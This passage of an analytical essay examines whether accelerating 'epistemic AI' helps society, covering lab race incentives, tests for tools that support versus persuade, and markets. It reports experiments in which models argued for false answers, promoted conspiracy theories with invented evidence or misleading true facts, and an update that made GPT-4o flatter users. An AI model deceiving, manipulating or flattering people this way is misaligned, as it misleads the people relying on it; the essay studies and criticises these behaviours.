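Any off-ramp of this kind depends on what developers choose to train. Goldhaber's reasons for doubt include bias, since AI companies have a strong incentive to make their advisers play down catastrophic risks. He also worries that flattering advisers may entrench their users' existing beliefs, and that nobody may be able to check whether the strategic advice is sound. Finally, trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than more capable ones.

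### Ignorance or incentives

The main objection to the argument from error is that many of the people racing to build advanced AI already know the danger. A commenter on Dai's post wrote that plenty of humans understand that building superintelligence now is unwise but cannot coordinate the world. If companies and states race because of their incentives, better information will help them understand the race but won't enable them to stop.

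Several AI insiders fit this description. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over the race. Hubinger and Pachocki were still working at companies competing in it, though neither could sensibly be called ignorant.

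In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. They accepted that "intense competitive pressure" meant no company could slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies may be safer if they slow down together, but each loses ground if it slows down by itself.

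Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk of catastrophe is 20%, and that one company's withdrawal would lower it only to 19% because its rivals would carry on. By withdrawing, the company would give up a 30% chance of winning the race. Even if it judges the risk perfectly, it should continue unless a catastrophe would be more than 30 times as bad for it as losing the prize (0.30 ÷ 0.01). But it should accept a deal that stopped everyone and removed the whole risk if a catastrophe would be more than 1.5 times as bad (0.30 ÷ 0.20). Accurate beliefs therefore do much more to make a company want an agreement than to make it stop alone.

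Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also warns that the incentive to break such an agreement secretly would be enormous, because whoever carried on while the others paused could take the lead. Cheating would be hard to detect, since training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic has done less on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he calls very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

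Advocates reply that incentives depend partly on beliefs. In a note to his 2024 analysis, Finnveden writes that participants in a race may accept a real risk of AI takeover for a better chance of winning if they see the gap between winning and losing as similar in size to the gap between losing and a takeover. He expects a state that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop the race between its own companies, since it can make rules that bind them all. He is less sure about races between states, but is "decently optimistic" that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at 20% or more.

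Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a typical incentive argument in September 2026. He said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His argument depends on two factual claims, that China would not accept a verifiable deal and that falling behind would be worse than the risks of racing. If either is wrong, he is making the kind of error Finnveden has in mind.

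There are also signs that shared alarm can lead to some coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and cites a White House accord that encourages companies to admit independent evaluators. Both are far from an agreement to slow down.

This reply does not fully answer the objection, because well-informed people still disagree about the most important facts. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. He expects safe superintelligence to require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. The two disagree about how long alignment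 will take and what China would accept. Better forecasting could help with both questions, but neither has much precedent.

Even a correct and widely accepted forecast would leave the problem of verification unsolved. Tools that monitor training runs or help draft treaties would address it more directly than tools that inform people. Some of the benefit that advocates expect from epistemic AI therefore depends on coordination technology being developed too.

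People may also lack the motive to find out what is true, and a better fact-checker does little for someone who doesn't want to use it. A comment on Forethought's article treats good public reasoning as roughly people's effort to understand multiplied by their ability to do so, and suggests that a lack of motivation may be most of the problem. People who feel threatened turn to groups that promise security, then speak and believe in ways that show loyalty. When fake material is everywhere, people may correctly conclude that they cannot tell what is true and stop trying.

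Finnveden answers that many people would accept the truth if it were clear enough. Better tools would help those who make honest mistakes and leave fewer excuses for those who use uncertainty as cover for beliefs they prefer. Even the commenter accepts that willingness depends partly on how hard it is to find things out. But human forecasting is a discouraging precedent. Finnveden concedes that it has not caught on, though he thinks many of its methods are useful. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people already score AI systems numerically and those systems will eventually outperform human experts by a wide margin. That is a good reason for an investment fund to want accurate forecasts, but a minister who has publicly ruled out a pause has much less reason to request a forecast that might show China would agree to one.

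## Telling tools that support judgment from tools that persuade or replace it

Anyone who wants to speed up epistemic AI has to decide which tools to include, and product labels don't settle this because one language model can do very different jobs. Suppose a city is debating a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. A councillor who supports the charge uses a model as a debating partner, asking it to attack her position before a public meeting. A group that opposes the charge uses the same model as a canvasser, having it message voters to talk them out of supporting the charge. The mayor uses it as an oracle, asking whether to introduce the charge and following its recommendation. Most advocates of faster epistemic AI would want to speed up the debating partner and would worry about the canvasser, but the oracle is harder to classify.

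### Five tests

Five questions help to sort such cases:

- Does the tool persuade people more easily when its claim is true than when it is false?
- Can the user check its reasoning?
- Does the user judge better afterwards, including without the tool?
- Would the user accept its influence after learning how it worked and who set its aims?
- Does it hold every side to the same standard of evidence?

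In his 2024 analysis for Forethought, Finnveden compares how well an AI system can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. He calls the advantage of true claims "asymmetric persuasion." He also suggests measuring users' judgment directly, by letting people talk to a system about a topic and then quizzing them on related questions. If people consistently did worse after the conversation, the system would probably be misleading them.

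Finnveden would check whether a system treats all sides alike by comparing its answers to questions that are similar except in what they imply for something its developer cares about, such as a political cause or the developer's own business. A more evasive answer, a change of tone or a different choice of sources would be a warning sign, as would contradictory answers to different audiences.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, adds criteria for the AI system itself. An agent should show competence, which includes distinguishing established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and explaining why experts disagree. Its claims should be falsifiable. On request, it should list its sources, explain how it vetted them and weighed conflicting evidence, and say what would make its conclusion fail. It should also be truthful, admit the limits of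 its knowledge and revise its views when the evidence changes.

The Google researchers also want agents to serve users' long-term goals as thinkers and to "scaffold rather than substitute" their reasoning. For example, an agent that sees someone's notes could ask what they think of the structure instead of offering to write the essay. The researchers admit that users may find this unhelpful or pedantic. The agent cannot always tell whether someone only wants the essay or wants to learn to write one.

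### Whether true claims persuade better

A tool's truth advantage determines how much people can learn from finding its arguments convincing. Suppose a tool argues for true and false claims equally often, and convinces a doubter with probability *a* when its claim is true and *b* when it is false. When it convinces someone, the chance that its claim is true is *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* equals *b*, that chance is 50%, so being convinced has taught the person nothing about whether the claim is true.

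*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if very persuasive AI is common and not reliably truthful, people lose their justification for beliefs they formed by following arguments. This applies even to their correct beliefs, because they cannot tell which of the arguments that convinced them were sound.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both probabilities. Undergraduates answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

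Each student first discussed a question they had answered with great confidence. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. By the formula above, a student who was persuaded had about a 60% chance of moving to the right answer. On the questions students were least sure about, the figures in the first experiment were 76% and 82%, which gives a 48% chance. The gap between 76% and 82% may well be due to luck, but there is no sign that the model was more persuasive when it was right.

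The advantage therefore seems to come from what people already know, and it disappears where they know little. This is a problem for the oracle, because people usually consult one about things they do not understand.

Experiments on conspiracy theories show that a model's instructions matter as well. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot respond to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and belief fell by about a fifth. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without presenting counter-evidence. This suggested that facts had changed people's beliefs, and raised the hope that the method would favour the truth.

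Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later tested that hope in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. In four studies, they randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against them mostly meant arguing for the truth. The last column below gives the fall in belief divided by the rise, so a figure above 1 means that arguing against the theories changed belief more than arguing for them.

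| Model and instructions | Fall in belief after arguing against the theory | Rise in belief after arguing for it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | 17.1 | 23.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | 25.3 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
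| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | 18.5 | 20.9 | 0.9 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as well as it refuted them. Adding a short instruction to be accurate cut its ability to promote them by almost two-thirds and left its ability to refute them roughly intact. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, giving each the same permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and the people it was supposed to convince ended up believing them 14 points less.

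Even with the instruction, belief rose by 4.6 points. A model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which researchers call paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study. A fact-checker reading such a conversation line by line might find little to correct.

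Arguments against the conspiracy theory had more effect than arguments for it on two other measures. In the first study, they changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. The fourth study asked people to write a mock social media post and say whether they would share it. The posts weren't published, because asking people to spread conspiracy theories would have been unethical. After a conversation that argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised that share by 4 to 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If people treat real posts the same way, accurate tools may affect what circulates more than what people privately think.

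### What happens to accuracy when developers aim for persuasion

Political opinions are a harder case than conspiracy theories, because both sides of most issues can cite some true facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with a model that tried to move them towards one side, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

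Tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, which many people worry about, added less than one percentage point of persuasion. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence had a larger effect. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift in opinion remained.

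The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. An automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of their 466,769 claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

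Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models prompted to produce many claims run out of good ones. If so, a campaign could require accuracy and still be nearly as persuasive on ordinary political issues. In the conspiracy experiments, the same requirement reduced persuasion considerably, presumably because there is little accurate evidence for a false theory. An accuracy rule therefore protects people better on questions of fact than on questions of policy.

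The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations averaged nine minutes, and nobody knows how many voters would discuss politics with a machine for that long. The study also measured agreement with policies, which have no ground truth, so it could not show whether people's opinions got better or worse.

### Whether users can tell a good adviser from a bad one

The Google researchers have doubts about their own proposal for checkability. They cite evidence that people may ignore complex explanations, or may trust a system more merely because it offers an explanation. The written reasoning that current models produce may also be a justification composed after the fact rather than a record of how the model reached its answer.

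Checking outcomes seems to work better than reading explanations. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model was right in all, half, or none of its first four conversations with a student. The researchers then measured whether the student adopted its answer to a fifth question. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the model always argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which students had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%.

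| Did students see the correct answer after each conversation? | Gave in to a model that had always been right | Gave in to a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, students could not use the model's record, and a consistently wrong adviser did about as well as a consistently right one. The same was true in the second experiment for questions the students were unsure about, where the two kinds of adviser succeeded 90% and 89% of the time.

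The conversation itself also had an effect. In the third experiment, the model persuaded 17% of students when it only stated its answer and 42% when it discussed the answer fully with them. In a fourth experiment, students followed the model's advice 83% of the time and human advisers' advice 65% of the time.

Students' confidence rose whether or not they had learned anything. In the first experiment, their average confidence on the questions they were least sure of rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this "the experience of knowing without the cognitive labor of judgment", which fits judgment-replacing AI well. The mayor who follows the model's recommendation may feel much surer about the congestion charge without understanding it any better.

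The students were also poor at judging motives. Someone had told their adviser to mislead them, but those who noticed that it was often wrong thought mistakes were about as likely an explanation as deliberate deception.

This matters for the test of disclosure because users cannot endorse or reject an influence they have not recognised, and their satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence of how it influences them. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, people rated the arguments of the model that promoted their conspiracy theory above those of the model that refuted it, and found the two equally unbiased. Across all four studies, however, ratings slightly favoured the model that argued against the theory.

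The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and another conversation corrected the false claims. Belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Most of these participants would presumably not have endorsed the influence if they had known about it beforehand. Because the correction came with the disclosure, the experiment cannot show what disclosure alone would do.

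### Whether users judge better without the tool

A tool can improve people's answers and still leave them worse at finding answers themselves. Psychologists call handing mental work to a device "cognitive offloading". It is often harmless, as with a calculator, but people need some ability of their own to notice when a tool is wrong.

Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot. But their accuracy on the new items was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

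The study does not prove that the chatbot damaged anyone's skills. Every participant used it, so there is no comparison group, and each person judged only a few items per session. The researchers mention fatigue as a possible cause. People's accuracy before they used the chatbot in each session also fell, but only by 7 points, which could be due to chance. The safest reading is that people learned nothing lasting from a month of being told the right answers.

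People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own, while people whose chatbot gave the answer straight away tended to be worse. But guiding questions were weakly associated with slightly lower accuracy during the assisted conversations. These are correlations from a small sample. If they hold up, a developer who measured only assisted accuracy would remove the features that help people learn.

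Education researchers have studied the same question with more people. In a Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found strong causal evidence in 20 of more than 800 papers relevant to primary and secondary schools. Students did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had access to AI, but the results were mixed when they had to work without it. Tutoring tools that led students through the steps looked more promising than general chatbots that gave direct answers.

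By November the number of such papers had grown to 52, according to the updated *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* from Stanford's AI Hub for Education (2026). Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, and the Hub warns against generalising from them. *Education Week*'s article on the review, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026), reports that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

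The economist David Deming reached a similar view. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he writes that the few good studies he could find in January showed clearly that AI without guidelines or guardrails harmed learning. After reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, he found some cause for optimism.

Larger claims that pool many studies call for caution. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All of them came out positive, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. School mathematics also differs greatly from judging a policy, because a pupil's answer is right or wrong and the teacher knows which.

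In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) name persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops between people and AI systems as the three main ways AI could damage a society's ability to reason, and they expect the three to amplify one another. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest how offloading could amplify persuasion. If people's own knowledge gives true claims their advantage, then people who stop maintaining that knowledge will be easier to convince of false claims. But in one result from Costello and colleagues, frequent AI users were harder to persuade than other people.

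Yang and colleagues also think that AI could improve reasoning enormously, but that "this will not happen by default". Their review is not independent confirmation of the experiments, because Jones, Hackenburg and Costello co-wrote it.

### One model in three uses

The table applies all five tests, and then the Google researchers' criteria, to the congestion charge. The verdicts are estimates based on the experiments above, most of which covered other topics and other kinds of users.

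| Test | Councillor's debating partner | Campaign's canvasser | Mayor's oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims persuade better | Probably, because she knows the subject and can spot weak arguments | Probably not, because many voters know little about traffic policy | Only if the model is usually right, since the mayor cannot filter out its errors |
| The user can check the reasoning | Yes, she can look up each objection before the meeting | Hardly, if the model makes twenty claims in a few minutes | Partly, but traffic counts will test its forecast only after the decision |
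| The user judges better afterwards | Probably, because she has practised answering objections | Only by luck, if the claims are accurate and balanced | The decision may be better, but the mayor's own judgment is not |
| The user would accept the influence if it were disclosed | Yes, she asked for a one-sided attack | Some would, if they knew who ran it and that it selected facts to move them | Yes, unless the developer has a stake, such as a contract to run the toll system |
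| Every side faces the same standard | Yes, if the model would attack the opposite view as hard | No, because the campaign has chosen the conclusion in advance | Yes, if the advice stays the same when a different party proposes the charge |
| The Google criteria | Supports her reasoning without replacing it | May be competent, but leaves out whatever hurts its side | Needs all of them, above all an audit trail and a statement of what would change the advice |

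The debating partner does well although it argues for only one side, because the person using it knows the argument is one-sided and has other sources. A lawyer or a sparring partner is useful for the same reason. The test of even-handedness therefore cannot require every conversation to be balanced. It also cannot require every side to come out equally well. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate whichever side it argued for, only 6% and 4% of its checkable claims on the two sides were false, and the weaker case then persuaded fewer people. In that experiment, holding both sides to the same standard produced the truth advantage.

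The test of improvement without the tool should not rule out every oracle. A mayor doesn't need to become a traffic modeller, and cities already rely on engineers whose calculations no mayor could repeat. But the mayor or someone on the staff should still be able to notice a bad recommendation. With little extra work, the staff could write down their own forecast before they see the model's and record which came closer. This would give the mayor the kind of feedback that enabled Jones's students to discount a bad adviser.

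Small changes can also turn a tool that supports judgment into one that persuades, or move a persuasive tool closer to supporting judgment. The debating partner becomes a persuader if it works out what the councillor already believes and flatters her for it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. A canvasser that named its sponsor, gave its sources and presented the best case for the other side would pass several of the tests, but few campaigns would pay for it.

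### Where the line runs

There is a case for drawing the line between tools. With the same instructions and the same kind of participants, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6 promoted them in 97% of conversations. The difference comes from the models and their training, and it matters to anyone who uses one as an adviser. A tutor that leads students through the steps also differs from a general chatbot in its design, whoever uses it.

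A careful model restrains only the people who choose to use it. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, with weights that anyone can download, and had a second model pick whichever of its draft replies seemed most likely to change the listener's mind. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign that met a refusal from one model could switch to another. The truth advantage also depended on how much users knew, and people's ability to tell good advisers from bad ones depended on whether they learned the right answers. Neither condition is a property of the software. Whether a tool supports judgment, or persuades or replaces it, therefore depends mainly on how people use it, though its design makes some uses easier than others.

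The strategy therefore requires more than building more tools of a certain kind. A project that makes models better at finding evidence and constructing arguments will help the canvasser about as much as the debating partner. To favour good uses, funders have to pay for the parts that make a tool's errors easier to find, which help an honest adviser but do little for a persuader. These include published track records, links from each claim to its source, and tests that swap the political details of a question to see whether the answer changes.

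It also gives funders a reason to start with questions whose answers soon become known. Forecasts of next month's inflation or next year's traffic give users the feedback they need to trust a tool to the right degree. Advice on whether to let an AI company train a more powerful model mostly does not, because the outcome may come too late or have several possible causes. Advocates care most about decisions of this second kind. A good record on traffic is some evidence that a system reasons well about those decisions, but much weaker evidence than it is for traffic.

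Funders cannot certify a use by reading a product description, because most of the tests need experiments with people like those who will use the tool. Jones and colleagues studied 420 students to learn how feedback affects trust in a single model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Models change every few months, so a careful evaluation can be out of date by the time it appears. Tests that developers can rerun automatically, such as changing the political details of a question, will keep up with new models more easily than a month-long study of people's unaided judgment, though the study comes closer to what advocates want to know.

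## Whether markets will supply truth-tracking tools

Many buyers lose money when they are wrong, and they already pay to avoid mistakes. An investment fund that forecasts inflation slightly better than its rivals can profit the same day. A lawyer who cites a case that does not exist may face a fine, and a doctor who misreads a scan may face a lawsuit. Governments employ statisticians and intelligence analysts for similar reasons. If AI makes accurate answers cheaper, all of these buyers will want them, and companies will compete to sell them.

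A commenter on Forethought's 2025 article about AI tools concluded that companies would build most epistemic tools without any special effort, because politicians want to know which policies will be popular and academics want to know which published results will replicate. The commenter wanted about 5% of people working on existential risk to focus on protective applications, rather than Forethought's 30%, mainly to help automate research on AI safety and governance, where companies have less incentive.

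Frontier developers also improve epistemic tools as a by-product of other work. Fact-checking and forecasting depend on searching the web, weighing sources and carrying out long tasks, and developers already work on these abilities for paying customers in other fields. In his 2024 analysis for Forethought, Finnveden accepted much of this and advised against projects such as making AI agents better at long tasks, because industry has huge incentives to do that work anyway.

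Competition might lead even sellers with bad motives to serve users well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes "ideal scenarios" in which competing AI providers give users the best possible outcome. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) assumes that each provider may be biased, but that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to what a given user wants. Under that assumption, every user does nearly as well as the providers' shared information allows if providers can tailor their answers to each user. But if they must treat all users alike, users learn essentially nothing in some stable outcomes.

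The assumption of mixed interests fails when all providers gain from the same distortion. Advisers paid by rival carmakers may correct each other's exaggerations, but none of them will suggest taking the bus instead of buying a car.

### Benefits that go to other people

When a person forms an accurate belief, most of the benefit often goes to neighbours, colleagues and fellow voters, who pay nothing for it. Economists call this a positive externality, and markets tend to supply too little of anything that produces one.

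Suppose a town of 100,000 voters holds a referendum on a flood barrier, and the right choice is worth $40 million to the town, or $400 per voter. A tool that explains the evidence would cost $500,000 to build and would raise the chance of the right choice by five percentage points. The tool's expected value to the town is $2 million (5% of $40 million), four times its cost.

A single voter has little reason to buy the tool. If one vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, then switching from the wrong side to the right one is worth 4 cents to that voter (1/10,000 of $400). Even if everyone paid the full 4 cents, the developer would collect only $4,000.

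An investment fund with $2 billion could use a similar tool to raise its annual return by 0.1 percentage points, which would also gain it $2 million. The fund would keep all of that money and could easily afford the $500,000, so the market would supply its tool but not the town's. Yet much of the fund's gain may come at the expense of whoever it trades with, so the benefit to society could be far below $2 million.

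The town council could solve the problem by buying the tool for everyone at $5 per resident. Newspapers, universities and public statistical offices exist partly because someone pays for knowledge that individuals would not buy. Truth-tracking tools will therefore be undersupplied only if such institutions also pay too little or too late. This is plausible where officials would rather not pay for advice that may contradict them. It is more plausible for risks that cross borders, because most of the people who would benefit live under other governments or have not yet been born.

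### Errors that buyers cannot see

Customers can punish a bad adviser only if they find out that the advice was bad. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which users leave a seller after seeing its AI system make something up. Sellers have a reason to take care because they lose future profits when a customer leaves. Competition lowers prices only to the point where taking care is still profitable, since a seller with no profit to lose would have no reason to do so.

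The model assumes that users see the error. Suppose a customer is worth $200 in future profit, and careful work cuts the monthly chance of a serious error from 10% to 2%. If customers leave after every error, careful work saves the seller $16 a month per customer (8% of $200). If they notice only one error in ten, it saves $1.60. If careful work costs $5 a month per customer, it is profitable in the first case and loses money in the second.

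Markets should therefore supply good tools for weather forecasting and computer coding, where mistakes soon show. They should do worse at long-range strategy, history or philosophy, where a confident wrong answer can go uncorrected for years. Most buyers of such advice are in the same position as the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who could not tell a good adviser from a bad one until they saw the right answers.

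Reputation helps a little, because a buyer can infer something about a seller's unverifiable answers from its verifiable ones. Independent testers can also check what individual customers cannot. But testing has the same spillover problem as the flood-barrier tool, since anyone can read a published test without paying for it.

### How much flattery users want

Many people like to hear that they are right, even when they could find out the truth, and companies train their models partly on what people like. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, came to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

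OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

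Both sides of the dispute can use this case. Ordinary commercial methods produced a less truthful product that did well on the measure of customer satisfaction. But OpenAI reversed the change within days and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The correction came quickly because the flattery was blatant. A model that slanted its advice slightly towards what each user hoped to hear might have passed the same trial and stayed in use.

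Experiments since then disagree about how strong the commercial incentive is. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In its three experiments, 2,405 people considered conflicts such as quarrels with relatives, either imagined or their own. They rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. The paper concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

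However, they compared a model that endorsed what the user had done with one that disapproved of it, and included no neutral option, so the result may mainly show that people dislike being told off. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Afterwards, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

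Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with versions told to be more objective or more flattering, four versions in all. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. On questions without such pressure, all four did about equally well.

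In the user study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lower than the default on both satisfaction (3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73, compared with 4.26). The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the default on either measure. In a separate writing task, people produced emails of about the same quality whichever version gave them feedback.

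The objective version differed from the default only in its instructions, so it cost almost nothing to make. A company could offer it right away, but one that watches its ratings has a reason not to. The study cannot show whether users objected to being contradicted or to how the model did it, because the instructions changed both. If the manner was the problem, a more tactful model could close much of the ratings gap.

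The best evidence against a race to flatter comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made decisions about investments, donations and other matters, some of them after talking to an AI model. The standard model gave 63% more arguments for the choice a person was already leaning towards than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people with opposite leanings closer together, and reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had expected people to move further apart.

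Participants did not want more flattery than they already got. They rated a more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that last difference could be due to chance. They preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by 5.6 points, without knowing which they were using. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. All were sycophantic, but sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. If the small upward trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version.

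The studies are consistent with each other if most people like some agreement but tire of too much. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell once the flattery became heavy. In most conditions, heavy flattery did not even seem warmer. Current models may already be near the level of agreement that users like best. If so, companies have little reason to make them more sycophantic, or to make them as accurate under pressure as they could be.

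Paid volunteers in short experiments may behave differently from people who rely on a chatbot every day. In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, looking for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated exchanges with more potential for distortion higher than others. Their ratings fell below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or on value judgments taken from it, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. This is what one would expect if customers penalize only the errors they notice.

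### Advertisers and owners

Users pay for a subscription assistant, while advertisers pay for a free, ad-supported one in exchange for users' attention. Suppose someone asks which air purifier to buy, and the honest answer is that their flat doesn't need one. A company that relies on subscriptions loses nothing by saying so, but one that earns a fee when a user clicks on a purifier loses the fee.

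In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest plans. It said the ads would appear separately from the answers and would not influence them. If OpenAI keeps that promise, advertisers won't directly bias the answers. The answers could still be biased, though, because a company paid per ad has a reason to favour answers that keep people talking, including ones that agree with them.

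In a 2024 analysis for Forethought, Finnveden suggested a law against paying a company to make its AI more favourable to the payer. Such a law would be hard to enforce, because a slight preference for a sponsor's products shows up only across thousands of answers. A tester could find it by asking the AI the same questions before and after a sponsorship deal begins, but an individual user could not.

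The owners of AI tools can have their own interests, and developers gain when their assistants speak well of them. Forethought expects commercial incentives to produce tools that oversell themselves and disparage their rivals. Competition protects users against some of this, since newspapers and rival companies will readily report a company's bias. It protects them less when the whole industry shares an interest, such as playing down the risks of AI.

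### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Fact-checking shows how fast the market can supply a tool and what it may leave out. On the social network X, users can ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether a post is true, and the answer appears publicly under the post. Professional fact-checkers could not answer so many questions so quickly. Charities did not have to pay for the service, because it gives people a reason to use X and Grok.

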